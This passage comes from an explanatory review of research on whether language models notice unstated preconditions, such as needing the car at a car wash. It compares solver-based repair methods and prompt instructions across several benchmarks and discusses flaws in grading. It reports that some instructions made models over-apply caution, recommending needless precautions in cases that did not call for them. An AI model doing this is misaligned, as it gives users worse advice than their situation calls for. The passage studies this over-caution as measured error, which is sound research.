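Suppose GPT-3 gives "The shell surrounds the yolk" a confidence of 0.9 and "The yolk surrounds the shell" a confidence of 0.6. (Both numbers are invented.) In a simplified version of the scoring, each combination of answers earns the model's confidence in those answers:

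| The shell surrounds the yolk | The yolk surrounds the shell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, but breaks the asymmetric rule |
| True | False | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 |
| False | True | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 |
| False | False | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |

The solver picks the second row, which describes a normal egg. If the two confidences were swapped, it would pick an inside-out egg, which is equally consistent. The rules contain no facts about eggs, so the solver depends on the model assigning higher confidence to correct answers.

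The real program considers all parts of an object together, so it has more information. If the model is confident that the shell surrounds the egg white and that the white surrounds the yolk, the transitive rule also supports the conclusion that the shell surrounds the yolk.

#### What the rules achieved

The repaired answers broke none of the rules, as the method guarantees. Their accuracy also improved, which is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee it. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.3% and Macaw's from 59.5% to 79.3%. The gains were similar (16 and 22 points) on the relations that all three crowd workers had drawn.

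These gains should be discounted a little because Gu and colleagues used the same four kinds of rule to expand the crowd workers' drawings into questions. Each relation became about four questions on average, so the 11,720 questions cover fewer separate facts, and correcting one fact about a tree can make several answers correct at once. The repaired answers still had to match what people drew.

The method also requires many questions for what it covers. An object with seven parts has 42 ordered pairs of parts, and testing 14 relations for each pair takes 588 questions. Like the sentence-probability detectors, the method needs access to the model's probabilities.

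Some of the rules would transfer to explanation graphs. "Antonym of" is symmetric, and a graph shouldn't contain both a "causes" and a "not causes" edge from the same concept to the same effect. But the best-known errors in this field don't break rules like these. "Fast food; has context; salads" doesn't contradict another edge, and neither "the car wash is 50 meters away" nor "walking saves fuel" contradicts anything else in the advice to walk. A solver can only repair conflicts between statements that someone has asked the model about.

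### Asking the model to check preconditions

For chatbots, the easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt. If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, a reminder to look for unstated requirements might be enough. The published results conflict on whether this works.

#### Large gains when every question has a trap

Jo tested several instructions on the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most effective was STAR, a method that job applicants use to structure interview answers. It makes the model describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

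| Instructions | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Expert-advisor role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and more background | 20 of 20 |

The facts given to the model included that the car was parked in the user's driveway, but this helped less than making the model state the task. With the role and STAR, the "task" line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. This fits how language models work, because "drive" becomes a much more probable continuation once the text mentions getting the car there. The differences between the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

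In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same short STAR prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 answers. When Jo put the STAR instruction inside the 60-line prompt of a real interview-coaching product, the model recommended driving in none of 20 answers with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

The likely cause is that the model gave its conclusion before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't improve the conclusion. The long prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics" and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which encourages it to give the conclusion first. One answer from an earlier manual test opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, noticed that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. But the long prompt differed in many other ways, and Jo didn't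 test the order separately. The follow-up also had no run without STAR, so it doesn't show how much STAR contributed to Sonnet 4.6's perfect score.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested three short instructions on all 1,145 impossible tasks in SaliTrap, with two models. One told the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the real-world requirements and, if they didn't, to say so and stop. Another told it to begin with one sentence saying whether the task was feasible. The third warned that the question might contain an impossible premise.

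| Instruction | GLM-5.1 avoided the trap (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided the trap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 13.4 |
| Check the requirements first | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Give a feasibility verdict | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| Warning | 47.8 | 34.7 |

These gains are large, but part of them may come from allowing the model to stop without doing the calculation. In many of its failures without an instruction, GLM-5.1 identified the problem and did the calculation anyway. The instruction to give a verdict reduced "late or never" responses to 0.2%, but GLM-5.1 still failed on more than half of the traps. It had presumably learned to state the problem without acting on it.

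Neither Jo nor the SaliTrap study included cases where the worry was unfounded, so an instruction that only made a model more cautious would also have raised the scores. In Jo's follow-up, all 100 STAR answers mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, which is some reassurance. But the model might also mention this to someone who only wants to buy a gift card and doesn't need the car there.

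#### Small effects in paired scenarios

CORE-100 includes such cases, because each of its scenarios has a version in which the precondition no longer applies. Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models:

- **Step by step:** think step by step before answering.
- **List conditions:** list the conditions that must be true for the goal to be accomplished.
- **Break down the goal:** split the goal into the steps or resources it requires.

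They also tried a fourth instruction, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. They left it out of the 12 planned comparisons because it hints at what the test measures. The table shows how each instruction changed selectivity, where a perfect score is 1.

| Instruction | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
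| Step by step | +0.009 | +0.001 | −0.013 | +0.004 |
| List conditions | −0.019 | −0.044 | +0.027 | −0.010 |
| Break down the goal | −0.056 | −0.014 | +0.010 | +0.041 |
| Imagine it unavailable (not planned) | −0.070 | +0.009 | +0.026 | −0.311 |

Only the gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 remained statistically significant after correction for the 12 comparisons, and six of the 12 estimates were negative. With the fourth instruction, DeepSeek R1 took the cautious action in 43% of the cases that didn't call for it, up from 12%, while its score on the other cases barely changed. A test with only trap questions would not have shown this increase.

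The lack of controls in the other studies can't be the whole explanation, though, because CORE-100 shows hardly any benefit even where the precondition applies. Without an instruction, GPT-5.4 missed about 8.4% of those cases, all of them scenarios where an object had to be present. Telling it to list the necessary conditions lowered the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. It's odd that a model could list the conditions for having new tires put on a car and still recommend walking to the shop.

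The answer format may be responsible. CORE-100 requires "A" or "B" on the first line, so a model that follows the format writes its list after its choice, unless it has reasoned privately beforehand. The same order seems to have made STAR fail in the long prompt. The format would also explain why the instructions had some of their strongest effects, good and bad, on DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before it answers. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but moving the choice to the last line could settle it.

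The instruction to list conditions had larger effects on the older Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which lets models answer freely. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which all ten answers were correct.

| Model | Precondition applies: before → after | Precondition doesn't apply: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8 → 82.4 | 58.9 → 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 → 57.0 | 28.4 → 58.2 |
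| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.5 → 84.5 | 60.3 → 61.7 |

Li and colleagues cite these figures to warn against relying on overall scores. Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose by 6.6 points even though the model got worse at noticing preconditions. The warning is fair for Llama, but GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt. Its improvement could be a real benefit of reasoning before answering, or it could come from the grading, since a judge model scored HOB and a program read the CORE-100 choices.

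#### The study that found severe over-application

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested four instructions of the same types on ten models, with far worse results. Average accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points where the precondition applied and, judging from the published averages, fell by roughly 40 to 46 points where it didn't. In CORE-100, by contrast, none of the planned instructions increased over-application by more than 5 points.

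A grading problem could produce a gap of this size, since the judge that was given the precondition in the CORE-100 study rejected nearly all correct answers of this kind. If the judge in the probing study was also given the precondition, much of the 40-point fall might be an artifact. But if a program read the models' choices directly, the fall is real and the two studies contradict each other. Readers need to know how the answers were graded before citing the result.

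A judge that rejected every correct answer couldn't explain the whole pattern, because it would also have rejected them before the instructions were added, when even Llama 4, one of the models most prone to over-application, got 50.5% of those cases right. But a judge could still misread some correct answers. A model asked to list conditions might write that a car wash requires a car, then correctly tell someone buying a gift card to walk. A judge checking for the precondition could mistake the first statement for the model's conclusion.

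Another result from the same study suggests that something besides the models' reasoning changed between runs. In the ordinary run, DeepSeek R1 was 9 points more accurate when the precondition applied than when it didn't. In a run with "thinking" turned on, the gap was 66 points. DeepSeek R1 always thinks before answering, so turning thinking on shouldn't have made such a difference. For now, the CORE-100 figures are a safer measure of over-application because they didn't involve a judge.

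#### Stating the precondition

Telling a model the precondition worked better than asking it to find one. In another part of CORE-100, Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", which states the obstacle but not the answer. Llama 4 Scout then chose the right action 97% of the time, up from 80%. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 87% to 98%, and GPT-5.4 from 92% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's gray cover, didn't help.

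This is useful for a company that knows what its customers tend to leave out. A car wash could tell its chatbot that a wash requires the car to be on site, although it should also test the chatbot on questions from people who only want a gift card. This approach doesn't help someone who is relying on the model to think of the requirement.
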